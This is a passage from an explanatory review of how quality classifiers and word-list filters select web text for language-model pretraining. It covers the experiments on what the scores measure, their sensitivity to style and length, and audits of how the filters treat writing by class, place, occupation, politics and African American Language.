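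The objection is weaker for the newer pipelines, because their classifiers choose among pages that have already passed rule-based filters and deduplication. But the experiments tested a copy of a 2020 design, and the main open datasets since 2024 use different examples of quality. Scores from a filter trained on Llama's ratings, for instance, might correlate better with exam grades, but the experiments didn't test such a filter.

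Penedo's team compared samples of FineWeb before and after educational filtering and found much more text about education, history and politics afterwards, and less about business, entertainment and travel. *Organize the Web* (2025) measured how much of a filter's benefit comes from shifts like these. The researchers sorted web pages by topic and format, then drew pages at random to match the mixture a quality filter had produced, ignoring the scores. For one of the two filters they tested, the random pages recovered 73% of the filter's gain on MMLU and 84% of its average gain.

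So that filter helped mainly by picking certain kinds of page, and much less by picking the best pages of each kind. The mixture of topics and formats explained less of the benefit of the other filter, DCLM's. Both filters clearly beat random selection with the same mixture, so the scores contain some useful information beyond topic and format.

### Better models, but not closer to the reference texts

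Filtering by resemblance may produce better models, but *The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) found little support for the obvious explanation, that text resembling the reference corpus is good to learn from. Most of the team work at Apple, and the machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper in 2026 under the title *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

They trained classifiers with several reference corpora, including OpenOrca (answers written by OpenAI's models), KnowledgePile (scientific blogs and papers) and ARC-Easy (the easier questions from ARC). They used each classifier to rank pages from RedPajama-V2, a very large web dataset, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the top-ranked pages, varying the fraction they kept. They then measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and how well it predicted the text of the reference corpus.

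Stricter filtering generally raised the accuracy. If it also brought the filtered pages closer to the reference corpus, the models should have become better at predicting that corpus. Mild filtering did improve their predictions, but beyond some point stricter filtering made them worse. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the reference, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference texts less well than a model trained on the unfiltered data. Accuracy and prediction improved together only when ARC-Easy itself was the reference.

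The explanation lies in what a classifier's score measures. Suppose that a kind of page *x* makes up a share *p*ᵣ(*x*) of the reference corpus and a share *p*ᵥᵥ(*x*) of the web data. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of documents from each would give it the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*ᵣ(*x*) / (*p*ᵣ(*x*) + *p*ᵥᵥ(*x*))

A page can therefore score highly because it is common in the reference corpus or because it is rare on the web. With invented numbers:

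| Kind of page | Frequency in the reference corpus (per million) | Frequency on the web (per million) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0.50 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 0.91 |

Page A is four times as typical of the reference corpus as page B, but it scores much lower because text like it is also common on the web. The filter rejects it, so the model is never trained on a kind of text that is common in the reference corpus. Nait Saada's team describe this as filtering the reference corpus as well as the web, because the selected data contains nothing like the corpus's most web-like parts.

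They checked this by dividing KnowledgePile into ten bands by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top band and sharply worse at predicting the bottom one. The top band was also the closest in content to ARC-Easy. Further training on that band alone raised a larger model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, but the same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile didn't help.

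For comparison, the team tried CRISP, which samples web pages so that their mixture matches the reference corpus as closely as possible. With OpenOrca as the reference, CRISP produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models did but scored worse on the benchmark. The classifier's advantage therefore can't have come from imitating OpenOrca more closely.

Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters work mostly by removing bad pages at scale, not by finding a small set of excellent ones. The evidence is good for the setting they studied, but their data, RedPajama-V2, may have contained many bad pages. According to Penedo's team, its makers had applied only one basic pipeline and left most of the filtering to users. The classifiers for DCLM and Dolma 3 run on text from which rules have already removed most of the junk, so removing bad pages may explain less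 of their benefit. The models Nait Saada and colleagues used were also tiny by current standards.

In another of their experiments, a strict second filter beat a loose first one. The team first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web data, and treated that selection as a new and practically unlimited reference corpus. A model trained directly on it reached an accuracy of 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with this selection as its examples of quality, and a model trained on the top 1% of pages under that classifier reached 53.8%. The team reported that filtered web text can beat the high-quality text it is supposed to imitate, even when there is enough of that text to train on. But the "high-quality" text here was itself a fairly loose selection of web pages, so the experiment doesn't show that filtered web text beats carefully edited writing.

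### Length as a false sign of quality

A classifier can use any feature that separates its two sets of examples, including features unrelated to quality. Nait Saada's team found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, whose answers are shorter than typical web documents, learned to associate shortness with quality and selected short pages. Changing the lengths of the OpenOrca training texts didn't remove the bias until the team also matched the lengths of the web documents used as negative examples. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile didn't have this bias.

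The rebuilt GPT-3 filter, by contrast, scored longer articles higher. Gururangan and colleagues found that, in the high school opinion pieces, doubling an article's length was associated with a score about 9 points higher. The length of an article could therefore raise its score under one classifier and lower it under another. Neither pattern reflects a decision by the developers that long or short texts are better.

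Nait Saada's team also compared models across several benchmarks and found that no reference corpus was best for all of them. DCLM's combination of instructions and Reddit explanations was a good general choice, while KnowledgePile was better suited to tests of knowledge. This fits the developers' view of quality as usefulness, provided they specify what the text is useful for.

### Another definition of quality

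Since resemblance seemed a poor definition of quality, Nait Saada and colleagues proposed one based on how models learn. They call a dataset "clean" relative to a "dirty" one if a model trained on the clean data predicts the dirty data at least as well as a model trained on the dirty data itself. If *L*(*A*, *B*) is the average prediction error on dataset *B* of a model trained on dataset *A*, the condition is

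*L*(clean, dirty) ≤ *L*(dirty, dirty)

A model may learn the patterns of English faster from clear text, and then do better even on muddled text than if it had trained on muddled text. The team calls this property "data-conditioning". It can arise because real training is imperfect and stops after a limited number of steps. With perfect training, it would always be best to train on the same kind of text as the test.

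They first tried the definition on versions of RedPajama-V2 whose quality they controlled by scrambling the word order in some share of the documents, from none to all. Models trained on less scrambled versions generally did better on the more scrambled ones too, as the definition requires. The exception was the model trained on the unscrambled version, presumably because a model that has never seen a scrambled document can't predict one.

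They then used a classifier with OpenOrca as its reference to sort the web data into bands by score, and found no such order. Pages with middling scores were cleaner, in this sense, than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%. A model trained on middling pages predicted the top-scoring pages better than a model trained on the top-scoring pages did. The team suggests that the middle bands may be more diverse.

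The scores therefore fail as a general scale of quality under this definition, though the definition is demanding. It covers only how well a model predicts text, while developers mostly want models that answer questions well, and the team's own results show that the two can diverge. It also doesn't measure whether the text is true. A model could presumably learn English about as easily from an encyclopedia with every date changed as from the original.

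### The same content in a different style

All these experiments compared different documents, so the content varied along with the style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tried to change only the style. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each one in the manner of Wikipedia. Their instructions were to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two educational classifiers from Nemotron-CC:

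| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages lifted over a cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The rise of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5 lifted another 6% of pages over FineWeb-Edu's cut-off. That is a large change, because the cut-off keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text to begin with. In a separate test with 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions had higher average FineWeb-Edu scores in every area.

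In one published example, a cheerful first-person review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it was rewritten with a heading and a description of how "a user" prepared the tea and found it sweeter towards the bottom of the cup. Its FineWeb-Edu score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would have put the review into an educational dataset. The score of a blog post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, while the score of a lesson plan about binary code, which started at 4.17, barely changed.

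Some of these increases may be correct, because the educational prompt explicitly rewards coherent, well-organised writing and the rewriting may have made many pages more coherent. That could justify a higher score for a muddled page about photosynthesis, but not for the tea review, which teaches nothing from a school curriculum in either version. The rewriting model will have made mistakes, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge, so the figures are approximate. For example, it added a closing sentence to the lesson plan recommending the plan to educators. But such mistakes seem unlikely to account for higher averages in all 26 subject areas.

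These results are the most direct evidence that the scores depend on style as well as content, and anyone who wants to get a page past such a filter could use the same method. Su and colleagues rewrote low-scoring pages for Nemotron-CC. Because style affects the score, a higher score after such a rewrite is weak evidence that the page has become more informative.

The small classifiers may have inherited this weakness from the language models they imitate. To find out, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave FineWeb-Edu's prompt to master's students on a language-processing course. Three students rated each of 100 documents, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a slightly newer version of the model behind FineWeb-Edu. But the researchers had picked these documents from those whose scores changed most after rewriting. The ratings are probably least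 trustworthy on such pages, so the gap could well be smaller on ordinary pages.

A gap in the average also matters less if the language model ranks the pages correctly. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared several models' ratings with people's on a similar scale in 35 languages. It found that one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, was among the worst at matching the exact human scores but did relatively well at ranking the documents. If Llama's scores are all too high by the same amount, developers can correct for that with a higher cut-off. The tea review is a different kind of error, because its new score would place it above many pages that teach more.

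### Machine-written text against Wikipedia

If the FineWeb-Edu classifier simply liked Wikipedia's style, real Wikipedia articles should score near the top. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, gives some evidence that they don't. The paper introduces SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of machine-written questions, reasoning and answers, based on about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Its makers used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 100 English documents from SYNTH and from each of five other collections:

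| Collection | Mean score | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 2.23 | ±0.13 |
| Nemotron-CC, high grade | 1.72 | ±0.16 |
| FineWiki (Wikipedia articles) | 1.64 | ±0.15 |
| Common Corpus | 1.49 | ±0.13 |
| FinePDFs | 1.34 | ±0.15 |
| FineWeb | 1.21 | ±0.12 |

Text derived from Wikipedia thus scored well above Wikipedia itself, which still scored clearly higher than ordinary web text from FineWeb. SYNTH's makers infer that the classifier doesn't favour encyclopedic writing, but Wikipedia's lead over FineWeb suggests that it does to some extent. It more likely favours text that explains things to a learner, which encyclopedia articles only partly do. SYNTH's documents pose a question and work through to an answer, much like the textbook chapter with exercises that the rating prompt describes.

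The comparison can't show that machine authorship raises scores, because SYNTH and FineWiki also differ in format and subject matter. SYNTH was built mainly from articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as the most important. The samples are also small, and SYNTH's makers had an interest in the result.

SYNTH, which scored higher, was also more useful for training. Its makers trained models with 600 million parameters on SYNTH and on FineWiki, and gave the FineWiki model extra training in following instructions and answering exam questions. The SYNTH model averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests, while the FineWiki model averaged 26.1%, hardly better than guessing. However, SYNTH contains many multiple-choice questions, so part of its model's advantage probably comes from practice with the format.

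The Wikipedia articles in the sample scored 1.64 on average, so most would probably have missed FineWeb-Edu's cut-off, even though GPT-3's developers had treated Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text.

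## Whose writing scores lower by class, place, occupation or politics?

A quality classifier scores a page from its text alone. But its scores depend on subject and style, which vary with where people live and what work they do, so it can rank some groups' writing below others' without anyone intending it. This is hard to measure because few web pages come with reliable facts about who wrote them. One team matched school newspapers to census figures, and another used website owners' descriptions of themselves.

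### School newspapers and their neighbourhoods

Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019. The team matched each school to house prices and education levels in its ZIP code, and to the rural population and 2016 presidential vote in its county. They expected schools in richer areas to have more resources for journalism and to produce articles closer to professional news.

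The rebuilt GPT-3 filter scored the articles from 0 to 1. An interview with a graduating student, who advised younger pupils to stay awake and drink lots of coffee, scored 0.001. A report on Nike's decision to put the American football player Colin Kaepernick in an advertising campaign scored 0.99.

The team then averaged the scores for each school and fitted a regression to 968 schools to estimate how much the average score changes with one feature while the others stay the same. They left out areas where the median home was worth $1 million or more, because the census figures stop there.

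| Feature | Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rural share of the county's population | −0.069 | A wholly rural county scores 6.9 points below a wholly urban one |
| Share of adults with a degree | +0.059 | An area where every adult has a degree scores 5.9 points above one where none does |
| Median home value | +0.010 | Each doubling adds 1 point |
| Number of students | +0.006 | Each doubling adds 0.6 points |
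| Public school | +0.015 | Public schools score 1.5 points above private ones |

All five are statistically significant, but the student-teacher ratio made no significant difference. Most of the results fit the team's expectation about resources, but public schools' higher scores are harder to explain that way.

Each effect is modest, but they can add up. Suppose that school A is a large school in a wealthy city neighbourhood and school B is a small one in a poor rural county, and that they are otherwise alike:

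| Feature | School A | School B | Calculation | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural share | 0% | 80% | 0.8 × 0.069 | 0.055 |
| Adults with a degree | 60% | 20% | 0.4 × 0.059 | 0.024 |
| Median home value | $800,000 | $100,000 | 3 doublings × 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Students | 2,000 | 250 | 3 doublings × 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Total | | | | 0.127 |

The regression predicts that school A's articles will score about 0.13 higher on average than school B's. If school B's average were 0.20, school A's would be about 0.33. GPT-3's sampling rule keeps 0.5% of documents that score 0.20 and 1.0% of those that score 0.33, so this gap would roughly double an article's chance of being kept.

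This is only an illustration, because GPT-3's rule applies to single articles and an average hides the spread of scores. Suppose every article at both schools scored either 0.01 or 0.96. School B would average 0.20 if a fifth of its articles got the high score, and the rule would keep about 14% of them. School A would average 0.33 if about a third of its articles got the high score, and the rule would keep 24%. School A's share would still be larger, but by a factor of 1.7, and both shares would be far larger than in the first calculation.

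### What a low R² means

The regression's features account for 14% of the variation in average scores between schools (R² = 0.14), so a school's surroundings are a poor guide to its score. If the scores and predictions both follow bell curves, the school with the higher prediction would have the higher score in about 62% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Single articles are even harder to predict because their scores vary much more than school averages do. For example, the 35-point difference between opinion pieces about the presidential election and those about food is nearly three times the gap between schools A and B.

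But a low R² mostly reflects how much everything else varies, and doesn't mean that the effects are due to chance or unimportant. A developer who filters billions of pages can end up with noticeably less text from poor rural areas even if many individual rural schools score well.

The regression also doesn't establish why the scores differ, because it has no variable for what the articles are about. If city students write more about national politics and rural students more about school events, the filter would score the city papers higher even if the prose were equally good. The rural students' writing would be less likely to stay in the training data either way, but a developer who wanted to fix this would need to know whether the cause was subject or style.

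Gururangan's team points out that the sample probably misses the poorest schools, which may have no website, and the richest, which may have their own publishing systems. The team suspects the trend would continue if these schools were included, but hasn't tested this. The census figures also describe a neighbourhood or county, and the students who write for a school newspaper may not be typical of it.

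### Rural or Republican?

In an appendix, Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the county's 2016 vote to the regression. Its coefficient was −0.114, so a county that voted 70% Republican would score about 4.6 points below one that voted 30% Republican. The rural coefficient shrank from −0.069 to −0.021 and the home-value coefficient from 0.010 to 0.003, and both were no longer statistically significant. The effects of education and school size remained.

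The team left the 2016 vote out of their main analysis because they considered that election unusual and thought wealth and geography were more plausible explanations for how students write than their parents' politics. This is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it, because rural counties tend to vote Republican and a regression can't easily separate the two effects.

The effect of home values also lost significance when the team added the racial make-up of each school, so the evidence on class is stronger for education than for wealth. The political measure is how a county voted, so it doesn't show that the filter gives conservative articles lower scores.

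### Ten million self-descriptions

School newspapers are a narrow genre, but *AboutMe* covers 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl that have an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves. Programs used this page to identify each site's main topic and its owner's occupation and country. Lucy and colleagues then ran ten filters on a different page from the same site.

Four of the filters were quality classifiers of the GPT-3 type, each trained on a different reference corpus. The others were a filter based on perplexity under a model of Wikipedia, a set of rules and four language identifiers. For most of the filters, the team looked at which pages would remain if only the top-scoring 10% were kept, and which would be removed if the bottom-scoring 10% were cut. If a filter's scores were unrelated to a group, it would keep about 10% of that group's pages in the first case and remove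 about 10% in the second.

Topic affected scores most. A classifier trained on Wikipedia, Reddit links and books, like the one used for GPT-3, placed 27% of the pages from news and media sites and 24% of those from film sites in the top tenth. It placed 21% of the pages from sites about homes and 18% of those from cleaning and repair services in the bottom tenth. Pages from a group of sites typical of personal blogs were common at both ends, with 16% in the top tenth and 16% in the bottom tenth.

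Which topics scored high depended on the reference corpus. The classifier trained only on Reddit links gave high scores to software sites, while the one trained only on Wikipedia gave high scores to sites about research, film and music.

Lucy's team also regressed the quality scores on topic, region, length and whether the owner was an individual. Under the GPT-3-style classifier, a news page scored about one standard deviation higher than a cleaning service's page, other things being equal. Individuals' pages scored 0.12 standard deviations higher than others, and the gaps between continents were smaller than 0.1. All the features together explained only 12% of the variation in scores between pages.

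### Occupation and prestige

The pattern for occupations closely follows the one for topics:

| Reference corpus | Pages most often in the top tenth | Pages most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), estate agents (24%) |
| Reddit links | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential property specialists (27%) |
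| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

Home inspectors may write well, but these reference corpora probably contain few pages on subjects such as damp basements. To test whether a job's vocabulary affected scores, the team picked out pages that used more of it than usual. These pages tended to score even higher in occupations that already scored well, but in the lowest-scoring occupations the extra vocabulary didn't help and sometimes lowered the scores.

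Lucy and colleagues compared each occupation's average score with its prestige, as rated in an American survey. More prestigious occupations tended to score higher under the four classifiers and the perplexity filter, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. All were statistically significant, but prestige accounts for only 3% to 5% of the differences between occupations. Salary was not significantly correlated with any of the four classifiers' scores, though better-paid occupations did somewhat better under the perplexity filter and the rules.

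An occupation's prestige has a small effect on its members' scores, and the topics they write about have a much larger effect. Developers who corrected for prestige but not for topic would still keep few pages by home inspectors.

### Individuals, organisations and national income

Nearly every filter gave higher scores to individuals than to organisations. The team had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay for editors. The GPT-3-style classifier placed 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations'. The rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

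Organisations scored lower than individuals partly because many are shops and manufacturers, whose pages list products. But under the GPT-3-style classifier, individuals also scored significantly higher than organisations writing on the same topic in 46 of 50 topics. The only exception was the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, which favoured individuals in just 16 topics. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, with more symbols and numbers.

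Quality filters may not systematically favour institutions over ordinary people. In the bridge example, the blogger scores lower than a newspaper, but most organisations on the web are not newspapers. A blogger who writes several connected paragraphs may well score higher than a firm selling bridge components.

Lucy's team found no significant relationship between a country's gross domestic product (GDP) and its scores, although earlier research had suggested that some language-processing models favour richer countries. Scores from the perplexity filter and two of the language identifiers correlated weakly with GDP, but the correlations disappeared when the team left out China, which has a very large economy and low scores.

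The team used total GDP, which depends heavily on population, so this result is weaker evidence about wealth than it may seem. India's total GDP is several times Switzerland's, although the average Swiss person is far richer. A test using income per person could have given a different result.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, report another unexpected result, though it concerns the people mentioned in a text, not its writers. They found the names of people with Wikipedia pages in a sample of Common Crawl and applied rebuilt quality filters. A filter trained on an open copy of WebText removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of the mentions of Western women. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 43% for men and 33% for women. The filter removed a larger share of mentions of men than of women, and this gap was much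 larger than the gap by origin. This doesn't show that the classifier responds to gender itself, because men may be mentioned more often on the kinds of pages these filters reject, such as sports results.

### Why pages from Asia score low

Several filters in the *AboutMe* audit gave low scores to English pages from Asia. CLD2, one of the language identifiers, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Topic again explains part of the difference, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial equipment and production, a topic that scores low regardless of region.

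The regressions control for a page's topic, length and type of owner. The table gives the predicted scores for pages from the United States and Asia, in standard deviations above or below an otherwise similar page from Africa. Each figure for the United States is the sum of the coefficients for the Americas and for the main English-speaking countries.

| Filter | United States | Asia |
|---|---|---|
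| Classifier trained on Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Classifier trained on Reddit links | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Classifier trained on pages Wikipedia cites | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | −0.14 | +0.02 |
| Wikipedia perplexity | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Language identifier: fastText | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Language identifier: CLD2 | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| Language identifier: CLD3 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
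| Language identifier: langdetect | +0.03 | −0.07 |

The disadvantage for Asian pages comes from the language identifiers and the perplexity filter. Three of the four quality classifiers gave slightly higher scores to Asian pages than to comparable American ones. Replacing the quality classifier but keeping the language identifier would therefore leave most of the disadvantage in place.

Lucy and colleagues found two reasons why the identifiers had marked paragraphs as not English. Some paragraphs were in English but contained many names of products, people or places from outside the English-speaking world. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or gave the same text in two. Identifiers usually score a whole document at once, so a page with a good English version and a Chinese translation can fail.

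The audit probably understates the effect because its data excluded pages that one language identifier had rated less than 50% likely to be English.

### The newer classifiers

These audits cover designs from 2020 to 2023. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit by class, place or occupation for the classifiers behind DCLM or FineWeb-Edu. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examines dialect in a study that includes FineWeb-Edu's classifier and variants of DCLM's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how FineWeb-Edu's classifier responds to style, but did not compare groups of writers.

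The closest substitute is *QuRating* (2024), which had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, compare pairs of texts on four criteria, including educational value, and then trained a smaller model as a classifier to imitate its choices. The researchers repeated Lucy's analysis with this classifier by drawing a random 10% of the *AboutMe* pages, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be chosen.

Selecting pages by educational value, a standard close to FineWeb-Edu's, kept 18% of the pages by pathologists and 17% of those by classroom teachers, but only 6% of those by bands and 7% of those by drummers. By region, it kept 8% of the pages from Eastern Asia and about 10% from both Northern Europe and sub-Saharan Africa. Selecting by required expertise kept 22% of the pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of those by quilters and by women who described themselves as "mommy". The researchers noted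 that several of the occupations whose pages were kept less often are traditionally female.

They found these retention rates slightly more balanced than those in Lucy's audit, but the balance depended on the random sampling. When they took the top-scoring 10% instead, the differences grew much larger in every category. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu both use fixed cut-offs, so if their scores follow similar patterns, their differences between groups are probably closer to the larger ones.

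FineWeb-Edu's classifier copies language models' ratings, so how those models rate different people's writing also matters. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) offers some evidence. It examines how models from three companies ranked texts without information about their authors. All three gave too few places to authors aged 25 to 34 and too many to those aged 65 or over. Differences by education and income were less stable, and many depended on the company or disappeared after adjustment for topic, length and tone. These models were recommending content, and a prompt about educational value might produce a different pattern.

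Auditing quality classifiers by place is now more practical. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses to assign a country or territory to 7.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, about a quarter of the total. Researchers could use these labels to count how many of each country's English pages survive FineWeb-Edu's filter. The results would be rough, because an address ending in .com gives little indication of location and a local address doesn't prove that the author is local. When a page declared its own region, even the labels that Al Ghussin's team was most confident in matched it only 41% of the time.

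### The political balance of finished datasets

Researchers can measure politics from the text itself, whereas class and place are properties of the author. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from six datasets for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" included text unrelated to politics.

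| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3, for a later stage of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's examples for following instructions | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's examples of preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

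Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets. The last two datasets are from later training, in which a model learns to answer users, so web quality filters contributed little to their much higher ratios. In a test on news articles that people had already rated, the labelling models recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher still.

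Ceron and colleagues then measured the balance of supporting and opposing documents in each dataset on eight policy issues, such as migration, welfare and policing. For each issue, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided the result by the total. If 900 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the score is 0.8. The scores of the four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96. They concluded that filtering and curation have only a limited effect on a dataset's overall political orientation.

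The correlation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because it measures whether two datasets have the same pattern across issues, not how one-sided they are. If one dataset scored 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6 on three issues and another scored 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, their correlation would be 1, although the second is only half as one-sided. Ceron's team found significant differences in how one-sided the more and less curated datasets were on foreign and economic policy.

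Dolma 3's ratio is closer to balance than RefinedWeb's. Dolma 3 used both rules and a quality classifier, while RefinedWeb used rules without a quality classifier. But the two datasets also differ in their sources and dates, so the classifier may not be the reason.

A classifier could plausibly tilt a dataset to the left by learning from Reddit users' votes, which supplied the examples of quality for several filters. Gururangan and colleagues note that in 2016, 43% of Reddit users identified as liberal and 19% as conservative. To test for a tilt, researchers would need to label the political leaning of text in the same crawl before and after filtering, whereas Ceron's team compared finished datasets.

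## How do the filters treat African American Language and text about minorities?

Researchers can look for dialect in the text itself, without knowing who wrote it. Most of this research compares African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with White Americans and common in newspapers and on Wikipedia.

These studies cover both quality classifiers and harm filters, which developers use to remove offensive text. Harm filters use lists of banned words or classifiers trained on examples of toxic language. A page can fail a harm filter and still get a high quality score, or pass it and get a low one.

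### A variety with its own grammar

Many African Americans speak AAL, though not all do, and some AAL speakers are not African American. *Data Caricatures* cites an estimate that 80% of African Americans speak it, or about 10% of all Americans. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, describes a common belief that AAL is just Standard English spoken badly. Linguists reject this. As ORAAL, a University of Oregon website about AAL, explains, every variety of a language follows systematic rules and none is more correct than another. Three features show that AAL has rules of its own:

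| Feature | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be driving | He drives regularly |
| Omitted "is" | He at home | He is at home |
| Multiple negation | Can't nobody beat em | Nobody can beat them |

The last example comes from Humboldt University of Berlin's *African American Vernacular English*, a set of teaching notes. "He be driving" can be true of someone who is asleep, while "he driving" means he is driving now. Using "be" for both is a mistake in AAL. In multiple negation, the negatives reinforce each other instead of cancelling out, as in Polish and Russian.

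A word-based quality classifier contains none of these rules, only weights for words such as "ain't".

### The word list behind C4

The best-known evidence that filtering removes African American Language concerns a harm filter. Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from Common Crawl to train the language model T5. They dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

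Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. They used an automatic detector to assign each page to its most likely variety of English, and calculated how many pages of each variety the list had removed:

| Most likely variety | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
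| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

AAL-like pages were thus nearly seven times as likely to be removed as White-aligned ones. *Data Caricatures* later reported a similar gap, with the list removing 37% of AAL-like pages and about 8% of all pages.

The filter removes any page containing a word on the list, regardless of context. One of these words is a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and Dodge and colleagues note that it is less offensive from Black speakers than from white speakers. The filter removes a page where a Black writer greets a friend with the word, just as it removes a page where a racist uses it.

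The list also removed a lot of text that was neither in AAL nor obscene. When the team sorted 100,000 removed pages into clusters by vocabulary, the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of them. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics. Among the identity terms the team checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to occur on removed pages. In a sample of 50 documents mentioning "lesbian" and "gay", the team judged 22% and 36%, respectively, to be inoffensive or not sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was supposed to catch, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. The team recommended that developers stop using word lists on web data.

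### A dialect detector built on tweets

The figures for AAL all depend on the detector from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). To train it without labelling texts by dialect, the researchers started with 59.2 million American tweets from 2013 that carried a location. They looked up the racial make-up of the census area each tweet came from, typically home to 600 to 3,000 people, and averaged the proportions for each user.

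They then fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one each for African American, Hispanic, Asian and white neighbourhoods. The model treats each tweet as a mixture of the four, with the user's neighbourhood as the starting guess, and adjusts the vocabularies until they fit the tweets well. It can then estimate how much of a new text comes from each vocabulary.

The detector works fairly well on tweets. Blodgett and colleagues found that habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with strongly African American-aligned language as in tweets by users with white-aligned language. But the detector considers each word separately, so it can't directly recognise grammar such as "he be driving", where every word is common in all varieties of English. It relies instead on vocabulary and spelling, such as "talmbout" for "talking about", which is about 810 times as likely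 in the African American vocabulary as in the others. It also picks up abbreviations such as "dnt", which are as much a feature of Twitter as of any dialect.

A transcript of AAL in standard spelling could therefore look like WME to the detector, and a page about rappers could look like AAL.

### AAL in 12 training datasets

For *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues ran this detector over 12 open datasets, using samples of the four largest. They flagged a page as AAL if that was the most likely of the four categories. The table also includes the version of C4 made without the word list:

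| Dataset | How its developers chose the text | Pages flagged as AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Little filtering | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | Rules | 0.12% |
| Dolma, first version | Rules and a toxicity classifier | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | Rules | 0.11% |
| The Pile | Web pages and many other sources | 0.08% |
| C4 | Rules and the word list | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
| OLMo 2, late-stage mixture | Mostly filtered web text | 0.03% |
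| OLMo 2, main mixture | Mostly filtered web text | 0.02% |
| DCLM | Rules, then a quality classifier | 0.01% |
| OpenWebText | Pages that Reddit users liked | 0.01% |
| RedPajama, first version | Partly a classifier trained on Wikipedia | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Rules, then an educational classifier | 0.0009% |

The detector flagged about one page in 550 (0.18%) in RedPajama-v2 and one in 110,000 in FineWeb-Edu. The RedPajama-v2 figure is rough, because the paper gives a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points and its page counts would imply 0.39%.

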